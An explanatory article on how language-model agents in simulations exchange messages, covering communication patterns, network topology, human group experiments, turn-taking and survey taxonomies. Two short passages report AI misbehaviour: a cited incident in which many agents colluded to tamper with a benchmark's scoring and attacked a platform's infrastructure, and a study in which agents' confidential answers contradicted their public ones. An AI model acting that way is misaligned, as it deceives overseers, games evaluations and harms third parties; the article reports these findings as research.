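# How language-model agents talk to each other: one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many communication in simulations

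## Agents, messages and the three patterns

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it. A language-model agent is such a model run repeatedly with its own instructions, identity and record of past messages. Agents can hold a conversation when the output of one goes into the prompt of another, and a program that runs many such conversations can simulate a town, a market or a jury. The builder of such a simulation has to decide who sends each message, who receives it and who may answer. These arrangements are usually classified by the number of senders and receivers, as one-to-one, one-to-many or many-to-many.

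### What an agent knows

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's parameters. Anything from one exchange that should affect the next must therefore be included in the new prompt. Anthropic tells programmers that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a program must resend the whole conversation with each request.

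The continuity comes from ordinary code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. It builds the prompt, calls the model, processes the answer and saves what should be kept for later. An agent's *history* is the set of messages the harness places in its prompt at the next call. The agent has no access to messages that are neither in its history nor in a memory it can search.

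*Synergistic Simulations* (Sprigler, Drobek and colleagues, 2024), a student project, shows that agents can talk to each other with a very simple setup. It ran three characters on one copy of a small model: Jerome, a barbarian; Bo, a high-class Frenchman; and Tom, an argumentative technology entrepreneur. The characters differed only in their lists of messages, each of which began with a different name and description. On its turn, an agent produced a short record with two fields, "message" and "to", and the agent named in the "to" field spoke next. Bo once sent Jerome a message that greeted him as "Tom old bean". Jerome still received it because the code used only the "to" field to decide who got a message.

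Prompts have a maximum length, so histories cannot grow forever. After every response, Sprigler and colleagues cut the oldest messages but kept the character description. They also stored short notes on past events and put the relevant ones back into the history before each action. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) deliberately kept histories short in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. Their agents play a game in which two partners each pick a letter and score if the letters match. An agent's prompt lists its last two, five or ten encounters, with one line each for its own choice, its partner's choice and whether they matched. The prompt also includes a running score, but nothing else from earlier encounters.

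An agent has a great deal of general knowledge from its model's training, so one playing a villager can talk about wells without being told about them. But it lacks knowledge of this particular village and may well invent details. The model's training also makes results hard to interpret. When agents settle on a norm, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, it may have arisen from their interaction or come from the training text.

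### What the simulations are for

Much of this work serves social science. In their survey *From Individual to Society*, Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024) note that experiments with people are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes unethical. The best-known simulated town, Generative Agents, had 25 inhabitants. After a user supplied the plan for a Valentine's Day party in a prompt, the agents passed invitations to one another and several turned up at the right time. Other researchers use simulated worlds to test policies. Van Duijn and colleagues review one such study, in which public accuracy labels and blocking particular influencers reduced the spread of misinformation, while encouraging comments did little. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend treating such results as hypotheses and pre-tests for field experiments. That seems right, since a simulation alone cannot show that its effects carry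 over to people.

Other builders want training data, because the supply of human text is limited and agents in an open-ended world can keep producing new situations to learn from. Still others want a sandbox for testing AI systems before they affect anyone. These builders study the agents themselves rather than using them as stand-ins for people. Such testing meets a practical need. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, and finally attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

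Games are a smaller field, but they are good for studying how agents talk. In Werewolf and Avalon, some players hide their roles, and a player wins largely by persuading the others. Mou and colleagues also count it as simulation when a team of agents plays programmers to build software or doctors to reach a diagnosis.

### Three patterns

The *pattern* of an exchange is the number of parties that send in it and the number that receive.

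In a one-to-one exchange, two agents write only to each other. In a negotiation, for example, a buyer makes an offer, the seller replies, and they continue until they agree or one walks away. In a one-to-many exchange, one agent sends a message to several others. For example, when an agent posts on a social network, the program copies the post into the prompts of its followers, who may act on it later but do not answer within the same exchange. In a many-to-many exchange, such as a committee meeting, each member can speak and all the members hear. A message in a meeting can have an *addressee*, the agent it is directed to, as well as an *audience*, every agent that can read it. When the chair asks the treasurer a question, the treasurer is the addressee and the whole committee is the audience.

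RecAgent, an early simulator, uses the first two patterns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*. They built it to imitate the users of a film-recommendation site. Each agent has a profile, a memory and six possible actions. Four are ways of using the site (searching, browsing, clicking and turning the page), and two are social. In "one-to-one chatting", two users talk; in "one-to-many broadcasting", one user shares something with others, for instance in a post or an advertisement. Both add to the receivers' memories. Before an agent acts, the program assembles a prompt from the relevant parts of its profile, retrieved memories, an instruction and the current situation, so a friend's old post can influence the agent only if it is among the retrieved memories. Activity levels follow a Pareto distribution, so a few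 agents take most of the actions, as on real sites.

Messages changed the opinions of RecAgent's agents. In one experiment, five well-connected agents watched a film and then shared their opinions by chat or broadcast, and after each round every agent scored the film from 1 to 10. The scores ranged from 3 to 8 at first but ended clustered at 6 and 7. Agents with more friends were more likely to change their scores. Chats and broadcasts ran together, so the results don't show which of them changed the scores, and RecAgent has no group conversation to compare them with.

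The three patterns are a working vocabulary that people use loosely. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes RecAgent's broadcasting as "one-to-many posting". *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between agents, puts point-to-point and broadcast messages under one heading, "message passing".

Some of the ambiguity comes from the communication itself. For a programming task, Sprigler and colleagues gave their agents a "chatroom", a list of texts that the program relays to the other agents. A single entry looks one-to-many because it has one sender and several receivers, but a whole session looks many-to-many because everyone writes and everyone reads. The classification therefore depends on how long a stretch one counts. It makes most sense to count a whole exchange, including replies, so a one-to-many post becomes many-to-many when its readers start answering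 one another. Intermediaries cause a similar difficulty. The same team simulated two flatmates who could speak to each other only through a third model, a moderator, and whether that makes two parties or three is partly a matter of taste.

### Five villagers and a well

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Five agents running on the same model, named Ines, Karl, Dora, Felix and Wim, must decide whether to spend their village's money on repairing the well. Each prompt includes the agent's name, a one-line character description, the question, and the fact that the well has been producing less water since the dry summer began. Only Ines's prompt also includes the fact that the pump is broken.

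Suppose first that the villagers talk in private, two at a time. Five villagers make ten possible pairs. Ines tells Karl about the pump, and her message is added to Karl's history. Meanwhile Dora and Felix, who haven't heard the news, may agree that the summer is to blame and repeat that view in their next conversations. If the conversations run at the same time and every informed villager finds an uninformed one, the number who know goes from one to two, then four, then five, so the news takes three rounds at best. Random pairing will usually take longer. Only the villagers Ines talks to get the news in her words. The others get a text that the model has written from an earlier one, and "broken" can become "getting old". At the end somebody has to collect the five votes, and in practice the program does this.

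An announcement is quicker. Ines writes one message and the program copies it, word for word, into four villagers' histories. What the villagers learn now depends on who makes the announcement. If the designer had picked Karl, they would have read his thoughts on the dry summer and nothing about the pump. They also can't ask Ines how she knows. An announcement doesn't collect opinions, so this version needs a ballot too.

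In a meeting, each remark is added to the histories of all the other participants. Ines has to mention the pump only once, and Karl can question her in front of everyone. But the designer now needs *turn allocation*, a rule for who speaks next. The rule could be a fixed order, or a *coordinator*, a program or model outside the conversation, could pick the speaker. If Ines comes last, the model will read four villagers' speeches blaming the weather before it writes hers, and it may not mention the pump at all. The histories are also longer than in the other versions, which makes the meeting the most expensive to run.

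A designer will want to judge such runs on coherence and control. *Coherence* is the degree to which a simulated conversation stays consistent with its facts, its characters and its own earlier turns without degenerating into repetition. A conversation loses coherence if Karl hears on Monday that the pump is broken and praises its smooth running on Tuesday, or if all five agents spend twenty turns thanking one another. *Control* is the designer's ability to make the simulation meet stated constraints, to predict its outcome, and to trace or correct its errors. With good control, the designer can guarantee a vote by the twentieth turn and can find the message in which "broken" became "getting old".

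A simulation can be coherent without being under its programmers' control. The flatmates that Sprigler and colleagues simulated at first ignored the flat written for them and made up another. The invented flat may have been coherent, but the programmers regained control of the setting only after they gave the moderator stricter instructions and showed the agents the permitted actions. Coherence can also fade with time, whatever the communication pattern. Three human raters judged whether the chats and broadcasts of 20 RecAgent users fitted their profiles and past behaviour. Most of the average scores were above 4 out of 5, but after 15 rounds all of them had dropped below 4 for both chats and broadcasts. The developers suspected that the memories had grown too full for the model to pick out what mattered.

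### Pattern and topology

A pattern describes one exchange, while the *topology* is the graph of which agents may send messages to which others over a whole run. The villagers' private talks could take place on a graph where anyone may talk to anyone, or on a chain where Ines talks only to Karl, Karl only to Ines and Dora, and so on down to Wim. Every exchange is one-to-one in both cases, but on the chain the news must pass through three other villagers before it reaches Wim.

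Researchers do not always distinguish the pattern from the graph. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares random pairs, a star, groups of three and groups of five across 22 models, and calls them all "topologies". Going from pairs to groups of five changes the pattern as well as the graph. The study's index of higher-order interaction was exactly zero for random pairs with every model, and one for the groups of three and five. The zero is not very surprising, because agents who only meet in pairs have no larger conversation to take part in.

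Agents that interact only in pairs can still reach agreement across a whole population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) paired two random agents at each step and had each choose a name from a list of ten letters, rewarding them if they matched and penalizing them if they didn't. Each agent's prompt covered its last five encounters and didn't mention a population. Groups of 24 settled on a single name, as did populations of up to 200. For three of the four models, the groups of 24 did so within about 15 rounds.

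In that experiment, any agent could be paired with any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also had agents interact in pairs, but limited each of 16 agents to exactly three neighbours in one of eight arrangements. Over 432 runs, more competing letters stayed in use in arrangements with tight local clusters or long paths than in well-mixed ones. A longer memory made the clustered groups settle faster and the well-mixed groups settle more slowly.

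The largest test, by Passaro and colleagues, covered populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, again interacting only in pairs. Because calling a model for every move would have cost too much, they used tables extracted earlier from four models. Each table gives the probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory of five encounters. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when anyone could meet anyone. The same word usually won in both networks, but not always. When 100,000 agents used GPT-4o's table to choose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run in the fully connected population and "he" won every run on the sparse network.

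The agents' positions in the network also mattered. On the most unequal network, a typical established word was replaced once 3% of the agents stubbornly used the other one, if those agents held the best-connected positions. In the worst-connected positions, it took 35%. A two-word game is very different from free conversation, and the tables stand in for live models, though they reproduce the live dynamics closely. The likely reason for such effects is the same as in the village. According to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the network determines the information each agent is exposed to.

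## Earlier research on conversation, groups and networks

Researchers studied how a network shapes a group's work long before language models existed. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Alex Bavelas developed a mathematical description of group structures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and one of his students tested it on people. Later, sociologists studied how people in a conversation settle who speaks next and who counts as a listener. Engineers building computer networks and the first software agents needed names for the places a message can go. Researchers in each of these fields noticed something about communication that the number of senders and receivers doesn't capture.

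### Five people around a table

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, seated MIT undergraduates in groups of five around a table, with partitions that hid them from one another. They could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots, and he blocked some of the slots to make four networks. In the wheel, four people could write only to the fifth. In the chain, the five formed a line and wrote to their neighbours. The Y was a chain with a fork at one end. In the circle, everybody had two neighbours and nobody was in the middle. These "communication patterns", as he called them, are topologies, and every exchange in them was one-to-one.

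Each of the five people in a group got a card showing five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it. A trial ended once all five people had thrown a switch for the symbol they thought was right. Twenty groups took part, five groups per network, and each completed 15 trials in about 50 minutes.

In theory, the wheel had no advantage. In a group of n people, it takes at least n − 1 messages to bring all the information to one person and another n − 1 to send the answer back, so five people need at least eight messages in any of the four networks. If writing and delivering a card takes one unit of time, the circle can finish in three units, the fewest possible for five people, but its members must send 14 messages to do so. The other networks need up to five units. Perfectly efficient subjects would therefore have been fastest in the circle.

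The real subjects weren't. By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups were sending everything to the person in the centre, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The circle groups never settled on a method, and most of their members just sent cards until an answer turned up. Leavitt reports these averages:

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
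| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors, all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors, last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Times varied so much between groups that Leavitt doubted he had really tested speed, and only the fastest trials gave a reliable difference. Most of the wheel's errors came from a single group, whose central member mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on. Any hub carries this risk because its mistakes can reach everyone. The circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them, a larger share than in any other network.

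A person's seat strongly affected whether they were seen as the leader and how much they enjoyed the task. In the wheel, 23 of the 25 participants named a leader, and all 23 named the person in the centre. In the circle, only about half named anyone, and their choices were spread over all five seats. The people at the centre of the wheel rated their enjoyment at 97 on average, while the averages for the four outer seats ran from 20 to 42.5. Leavitt attributed this to independence, because a person on the rim sends off one card and then waits for someone else to solve the problem. Classifying communication only by the number of parties misses this difference between the centre and the rim.

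The slots limited who could act as the hub but didn't determine who did. A chain also works if everyone passes information to one end, and in some chain groups the middle person tried to avoid the responsibility by passing everything to a neighbour.

The advantage of having a centre seems to depend on the task being very easy, as finding a common symbol is. *The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* (Mantei, 1981) drew on later experiments to advise managers of software projects. Centralized groups did better on simple problems and decentralized groups on difficult ones, where the extra messages helped. Mantei also reports that the psychologist Marvin Shaw found a centre prone to saturation, meaning that it receives more information than one person can handle. A language model at a hub is similarly limited by the length of its prompt. Mantei is less careful about the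 original experiments, stating without qualification that decentralized groups take more time, although the thesis supports this only for the fastest trials.

Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon examined whether groups had simply used their networks badly in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). According to a summary by the political scientist David Lazer, quoted on the blog Zenpundit, groups in which everyone could write to everyone sometimes beat groups with a hub, depending on how they used their channels. Shaw and Rothschild, in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets* (1956), kept groups in one network for several days. When everyone could reach everyone, most groups settled into each member telling all the others. Groups with a hub organized themselves around it, and groups in which each person could reach several others,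 but not all, appeared completely disorganized. Shane, in *A Simulation Study of One and Two Level Hierarchical Communication Networks*, suspected that 20 years of results about productivity had been inconsistent because the sessions, of 60 problems or fewer, were too short. On this evidence, no network is best for every task.

### Who speaks next

The students at the table could write whenever they liked, several at a time. People talking aloud mostly speak one at a time, with very short gaps and without a fixed order. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), used recordings of everyday talk to explain how they manage it. Speakers build their turns out of sentences, clauses, phrases or single words, and listeners can usually tell in advance where one of these will end. At each possible end, three rules apply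 in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking her a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

If the speaker continues, the same rules apply at the next point where the turn could end. Their order prevents two people from having a claim to the same turn. Without it, the person the speaker selected and a person who jumped in would both be entitled to talk.

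The turn-taking rules matter little when only two people are talking. When Ines talks to Karl about the well, she can select only Karl as the next speaker, and only Karl can take over from her. Their turns therefore alternate, and only the length of each turn is left open. Karl can pause before replying because nobody else can take his turn.

That changes when Dora joins them. If Karl waits, Dora may start and then select Ines, so Karl has to speak at the first opportunity. If Ines wants Karl to answer, she has to select him before her first sentence ends. Both pressures make turns shorter. With four people, the conversation can also split in two. In one of the recordings, Lori asks Ben about his new hearing aid while Max asks Bill whether the salami is dry, and both conversations continue for a while.

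Sacks and colleagues also found that the person who spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak next. For example, someone who asks a short question such as "Where?" gives the turn back to the person who has just spoken. This makes no difference between two people, but in a larger group it concentrates talk among a few members and can leave the rest out.

Addressing someone is different from selecting them to speak next. In another recording, Sharon asks Mark whether he has come to talk to Karen, which selects Mark. Mark addresses his answer to Sharon without selecting her, and after Ruthie laughs, Karen replies. The flatmates and barbarians that Sprigler and colleagues simulated couldn't have had this conversation, because the agent named in the "to" field always spoke next, so addressing an agent also selected it.

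Ways of allocating turns range from conversation, where speakers are chosen one turn at a time, to formal debate, where the rules fix the whole order of speakers beforehand. A meeting with a chair lies in between. The chair has the right to speak first and after every other speaker, and can use those turns to select the next one. Fixing the order makes it possible to give everyone an equal share, while choosing turn by turn leaves the largest number of people eligible for each turn. Designers of language-model agents face the same choice, but the second rule of conversation is hard to apply when a program calls its models one after another. That rule gives the turn to whoever starts first, and models called in sequence don't compete to start.

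### Who is listening

A turn also has listeners who are not addressed and do not speak next. In *Footing* (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981), Goffman argued that "hearer" is too crude a word for them. As Goodwin (2004) recounts in *Participation*, Goffman first separated ratified participants, who have an accepted place in the conversation, from bystanders, who are everyone else within earshot. Ratified participants may be addressed or unaddressed, and bystanders may overhear by accident or eavesdrop.

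Goffman calls each person's relation to an utterance their participation status, and all these relations together the participation framework of that moment. The framework can change from one remark to the next. If Karl whispers to Dora during the village meeting, that is "byplay", a side exchange among ratified participants. If he says something to a passer-by, it is "crossplay", and if two passers-by murmur to each other, it is "sideplay". Any of these becomes collusion when the people involved try to hide it. A remark can also have a target who isn't its addressee, as when Felix praises punctual people to Wim so that Dora, who came late, will hear.

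Lectures and broadcasts have their own frameworks. The audience at a speech is supposed to appreciate what it hears, and Goffman observes that its members imagine a reply without saying it. Radio presenters are under pressure to talk as if to one listener, although thousands may be tuned in. In a play, characters can speak privately to each other within the story, but the actors make sure the audience can hear them. A researcher who reads the transcript of a simulated conversation is in much the same position as the audience at a play.

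*Interactive Footing* (2007) objects that this is a typology of participants and doesn't explain how they build an utterance together. Listeners affect what a speaker can do, and they differ in ways that a list of roles can't specify in advance. According to *Audience Diversity Participation and Interpretation* (1986), the topic alone can divide an audience, because some members know enough to take part and others don't. If Ines starts talking about valves at the meeting, the one other villager who understands pumps may be the only person able to join in.

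There is evidence that language models also change their answers depending on who can read them, even when the exchange always has two parties. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents debated decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn an agent gave a public answer, which its partner could read, and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential and which no agent later saw. Normally the two answers took opposite sides about 3% of the time. When the prompts gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with its partner, that agent's answers took opposite sides roughly 40% of the time across ten models. When that reason was the pair's shared past, the rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The off-the-record answers are also model outputs and needn't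 be more sincere than the public ones.

### Dialogue with more than two parties

Computational linguists faced the same questions when they tried to build systems that could follow a group conversation. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) follows the psycholinguist Holly Branigan in defining a multi-party conversation as one with more than two participants. The computer scientist David Traum described what changes for a dialogue system when there are more than two, including participants' roles, how they manage turns and how they keep track of several topics.

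Much of the available data doesn't show these changes. Penzo and colleagues point out that social media sites often attach each post to exactly one earlier post, even if the writer is answering three people. Their own format for a turn therefore records a speaker, a message and a list of addressees. They also want each message in a good conversation to be addressed to the smallest group it concerns.

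In a conversation between two people, the addressee and the next speaker are obvious. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) studied recorded meetings of four people, where both are less obvious. Of about 4,000 utterances, 48% were addressed to the group, 31% to one person, and 22% to nobody in particular. People who followed the recordings predicted the next speaker with an F1 score of about 60%, a measure that accounts for both missed and false predictions. Language models given only the transcript did better, though the people weren't native English speakers, which may have lowered their score.

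### Unicast, multicast and broadcast

Computer networks have a simpler vocabulary, because a network only has to deliver a message, regardless of who answers it. Unicast sends a message to one machine. Broadcast sends it to every machine on a local network, including those that have no use for it. Multicast sends it to a group. On the internet, a multicast sender addresses a single copy to the group, and routers duplicate it where the paths to the members diverge. Machines join or leave the group themselves, and the sender doesn't need a list of members.

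Unicast, multicast and broadcast differ in who chooses the receivers. In unicast the sender chooses them, in multicast the receivers choose themselves by joining, and a broadcast goes to everyone on the network. In these terms, a post that reaches only its author's followers is a multicast, although RecAgent's developers use the word "broadcasting" for their agents' posts. Each term describes a single transmission, so none of them means many-to-many. A network carries a group call as separate streams, one for each person talking.

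Media researchers use the terms one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many. Letters and telephone calls are one-to-one media, newspapers and television are one-to-many, and mailing lists and internet forums are many-to-many. A forum differs from a newspaper in that any reader can reply to all the others without having to persuade an editor to print a letter.

### Messages that state their purpose

Software agents exchanged messages long before they could write prose. In the early 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) gave those messages a standard form, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later introduced another standard language. Both build on speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people perform actions by speaking, such as promising, ordering or warning. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues note that such languages model an interaction as a history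 of communicative acts.

Every FIPA message must include one of 22 acts, such as "inform", "request", "propose" or "refuse". Other fields can give the sender, one or more receivers, the content, the message's conversation, and the agent that should get the reply. If Ines and Karl were such agents, she could send him the news about the pump as an "inform". If she sent him "repair the well" as a "request", he could agree or refuse. She could also "propose" to repair it herself, which he would then accept or reject.

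In the contract net, a common procedure for sharing out work, one agent sends a call for proposals to many others. Each replies privately with an offer or a refusal, and the first agent then accepts one or more of the offers. The procedure starts as one-to-many and continues as a series of one-to-one exchanges, but the acts, such as calling for proposals or making an offer, and the conversation's identifier link the messages into a single negotiation.

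FIPA's definition of the label "inform" requires, among other things, that the sender believe the content and want the receiver to believe it too. Nobody can check this by reading the message. An agent that writes ordinary language needs no label, but the model that receives "the pump is broken" then has to infer whether it is a report, a warning or a bid for the village's money.

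## Classifications of communication between language-model agents

FIPA's 22 acts classify a message by its purpose. Surveys of language-model agents mostly classify something larger, such as a whole system, and use different criteria. In MetaGPT, for example, agents play the product manager, architect and engineers of a software company and coordinate by exchanging documents. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, cite it as the origin of the "shared message pool". *Beyond Self-Talk* lists it as a "team" that communicates through a "blackboard". Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, call its communication "explicit" and its organization "hybrid". These labels are compatible because they describe different features: where the messages are stored, how the agents divide up the work, whether they write to one another at all,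 and who is in charge. None of the labels gives the number of senders and receivers.

### The shape of a whole system

Guo and colleagues sort systems by the agents' aims (cooperative, debating or competitive) and, separately, by the structure of their communication. The structure has four categories:

- In a layered structure, the agents form levels and talk mostly within their own level or to an adjacent one. A system named DyLAN, for example, arranges its agents in successive layers, selects among them during the run and can stop early.
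- In a decentralized structure, agents write directly to each other. This is common in simulated worlds.
- In a centralized structure, one agent or a small group coordinates, and the others communicate mainly through it.
- With a shared message pool, agents publish messages in a common store and subscribe to those that matter for their roles.

Layered, decentralized and centralized structures are topologies, so each can contain more than one pattern. If Ines is the hub of the village, the other four villagers write to her (many-to-one), and she then writes to all four (one-to-many). Leavitt's wheel did the same when it worked perfectly, with four cards going to the hub and four coming out. The label "centralized" covers both patterns, whether or not the hub sends everyone the same text.

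The message pool differs from the other three because it is defined by a store rather than a set of links. Everyone can write to it and read from it, so its reach is many-to-many. But an engineer who fetches a design document from the pool needn't answer it, and the architect may never learn who read it, so a pool can run for a long time without anything like a conversation. It is closer to multicast, except that an agent's profile determines its subscriptions, so a designer who writes the profiles indirectly chooses the readers.

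Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, builds on this scheme but finds some of its classes arbitrary or too broad. He prefers one that Maldonado and colleagues devised for multi-agent systems in general. It describes each system by whether some agents have authority over others, whether the membership and the links between agents can change, whether the agents are alike, and whether they form groups within a larger group. In one system with changing links, an agent that gives the same answer twice leaves the discussion. In one with nested groups, several groups discuss separate topics and an extra model merges their results.

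This allows finer descriptions, although how alike the agents are isn't a property of their communication. Tillmann's definition of a topology is more useful than the classes. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second can see the first one's output. Such a drawing can represent a hub, a chain or a meeting without a name for each, but it can't show who speaks first.

The five architectures in *Beyond Self-Talk* are flat, hierarchical, team, society and hybrid. "Flat" and "hierarchical" describe rank, "team" describes the division of work, and "society" describes what the agents simulate, a community with shared norms. Because these criteria differ, one system can fit two categories, as when a flat network of agents simulates a community. "Hybrid" systems combine several of the other architectures. Qi and colleagues use a single criterion, the location of authority, to divide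 systems into centralized and distributed, but they also need a hybrid category for systems with central planning and local execution.

### How information gets from one agent to another

*Beyond Self-Talk* also divides "communication paradigms" into message passing (to one agent or to all), speech acts, and the blackboard (a central store much like the message pool).

Message passing and blackboards are ways of delivering a message, whereas a speech act is a message with a certain purpose, so one message can be both passed and a speech act. If Ines sends Karl the words "repair the well", she is passing a message and also making a request, which is a speech act. The survey's table assigns message passing to all but three of more than 60 published systems, often together with another paradigm, so the classification does little to distinguish them. The labels are also inconsistent. The survey's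 text presents GameChat, in which agents negotiate their way through tight spaces, as an example of message passing, and MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation, as an example of a blackboard, but the table labels GameChat only as speech act and MDTeamGPT only as message passing.

Its treatment of speaking order is clearer. Agents can talk one at a time, each reading all earlier messages before it writes. This keeps the context clear, but the waiting time grows with the number of turns, and an early mistake carries into every later turn. Agents can also talk simultaneously, which is faster and produces more varied ideas, but leads to contradictions and replies to outdated messages. In a third arrangement, a summarizer agent condenses the simultaneous messages for everyone. This makes the agents consistent again, but they have to wait for the summary, and the summarizer may misreport what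 they wrote.

These classifications assume that agents send messages. Qi and colleagues write an explicit message as m(i→j, t), a text that agent i sends to agent j at time t. They contrast this with implicit communication, in which an agent infers what others want from what they do. In one experiment they review, language-model agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated rounds just by observing one another's choices. Similarly, in the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, each partner sees which letter the other picked, but neither writes to the other. Such an encounter can reasonably be called one-to-one if a visible choice counts as a message.

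*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which people work alongside agents. It uses the structures of Guo and colleagues, except that it moves the message pool to a separate list of "modes", which also includes conversation and observation. Each system then has both a structure and a mode. This seems to be an improvement, because a pool can exist with or without an agent in charge of it.

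### Who or what takes part

Zou and colleagues also come closest to classifying communication by the number of parties. They distinguish systems with one person and one agent, one person and several agents, several people and one agent, and several people and several agents. However, they count everyone present rather than those involved in each exchange. A system in which two people share one agent therefore gets the same label whether each person consults the agent privately or all three talk in one chat.

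Other classifications concern what the parties represent. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, cover programs that imitate people in conversation, for instance to test a chatbot. They define a conversation as a sequence of turns, each made up of a speaker and an utterance. The simulator's task is to draw the next utterance from

P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ),

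where uₜ is the utterance at turn t, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, and Ψ is what the model knows about the speaker, such as age, interests or past chats. A turn has no addressee, unlike in the format that Penzo and colleagues use for larger groups.

Ni and colleagues sort simulations into human–AI, human–human, AI–AI and many-human–AI. A language model writes the "human" lines too, so the categories differ in the instructions it receives. In a human–human simulation, both speakers have profiles. In an AI–AI simulation, two models get a general opening prompt and usually no profiles. Ines and Karl's private talk about the well would count as human–human because both have profiles. If the designer deleted their names and character descriptions, the same exchange would become AI–AI, even though the number of parties and the path of each message would stay the same.

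Human–AI, human–human and AI–AI simulations all have two parties by definition, and only the many-human–AI category has more. Its formula for n people consists of n sequences. Sequence j is made up of pairs (aₜ, uₜʲ), where aₜ is the AI's turn and uₜʲ is person j's. The AI's turn has no index for the person, so the same turn appears in all n sequences. The AI therefore sends one text to everybody and gets n texts back. The people can react to each other only if the shared conversation in their prompts includes what the others wrote, and the notation has no way to mark a remark from one person to another. The formula therefore fits a seminar with an AI tutor well, but not a quarrel among the students.

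Ni and colleagues put Generative Agents in a fifth, hybrid class because it does not fit any of the other four. Its simulated town is a community of AI agents whose individual conversations resemble those between people.

Protocols need yet another kind of classification. A protocol is a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages, and it allows programs from different builders to work together. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, examined nine open-source protocols, among them Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). They followed a method that the information-systems researcher Robert Nickerson and colleagues developed for building taxonomies. It alternates between collecting features from real examples and trying out features from theory, until a round yields no new dimension.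 After five rounds they had five dimensions:

- Counterparty: another agent, a "context" such as a tool or a database, or both.
- Payload: structured data, conversation, or both.
- Interaction state: whether the protocol keeps track of a session from one message to the next.
- Discovery mechanism: whether an agent must already know the other's address or can find it, for example in a central registry.
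- Schema flexibility: one message format, several formats fixed in advance, or formats that the agents negotiate as they go.

All seven agent-to-agent protocols keep track of a session and can carry both text and structured data. MCP, which connects an agent to tools, has no session in its core design. None of the five dimensions includes the number of receivers. "Counterparty" refers to the kind of party at the other end. A program uses A2A in the same way whether it sends one request or fifty, and whether the fifty make up an announcement depends on the program.

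### Agents that learn whom to address

A survey by Chen and colleagues (2026) covers language-model agents and older kinds of learning agents. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), it sorts the work by "five Ws": who communicates with whom, when, what and why. The question "with whom" has received most attention in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs share an environment and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The programs often send each other lists of numbers instead of sentences, and they can learn what to send and to whom.

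A figure caption in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists four modes of communication: broadcasting, networked, neighborhood and targeted. The paper's definitions differ slightly from this list, because they include no communication and treat communication between neighbours as a kind of networked communication. In broadcast communication, every agent sends messages to every other agent. In networked communication, an agent sends messages only to agents it has a link with, and the links may depend on distance and change as the agents move. In targeted communication, agents choose what to send, to whom or when.

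The criterion is who picks the receivers, as with unicast and multicast, rather than how many there are, so a targeted message can go to one agent or to ten. "Broadcast", which elsewhere means one sender and many receivers, here describes a round in which every agent sends a message to all the others. With n agents, such a round delivers n(n − 1) messages, or 20 for the five villagers and 9,900 for a hundred agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues warn that agents then have to process a lot of irrelevant information.

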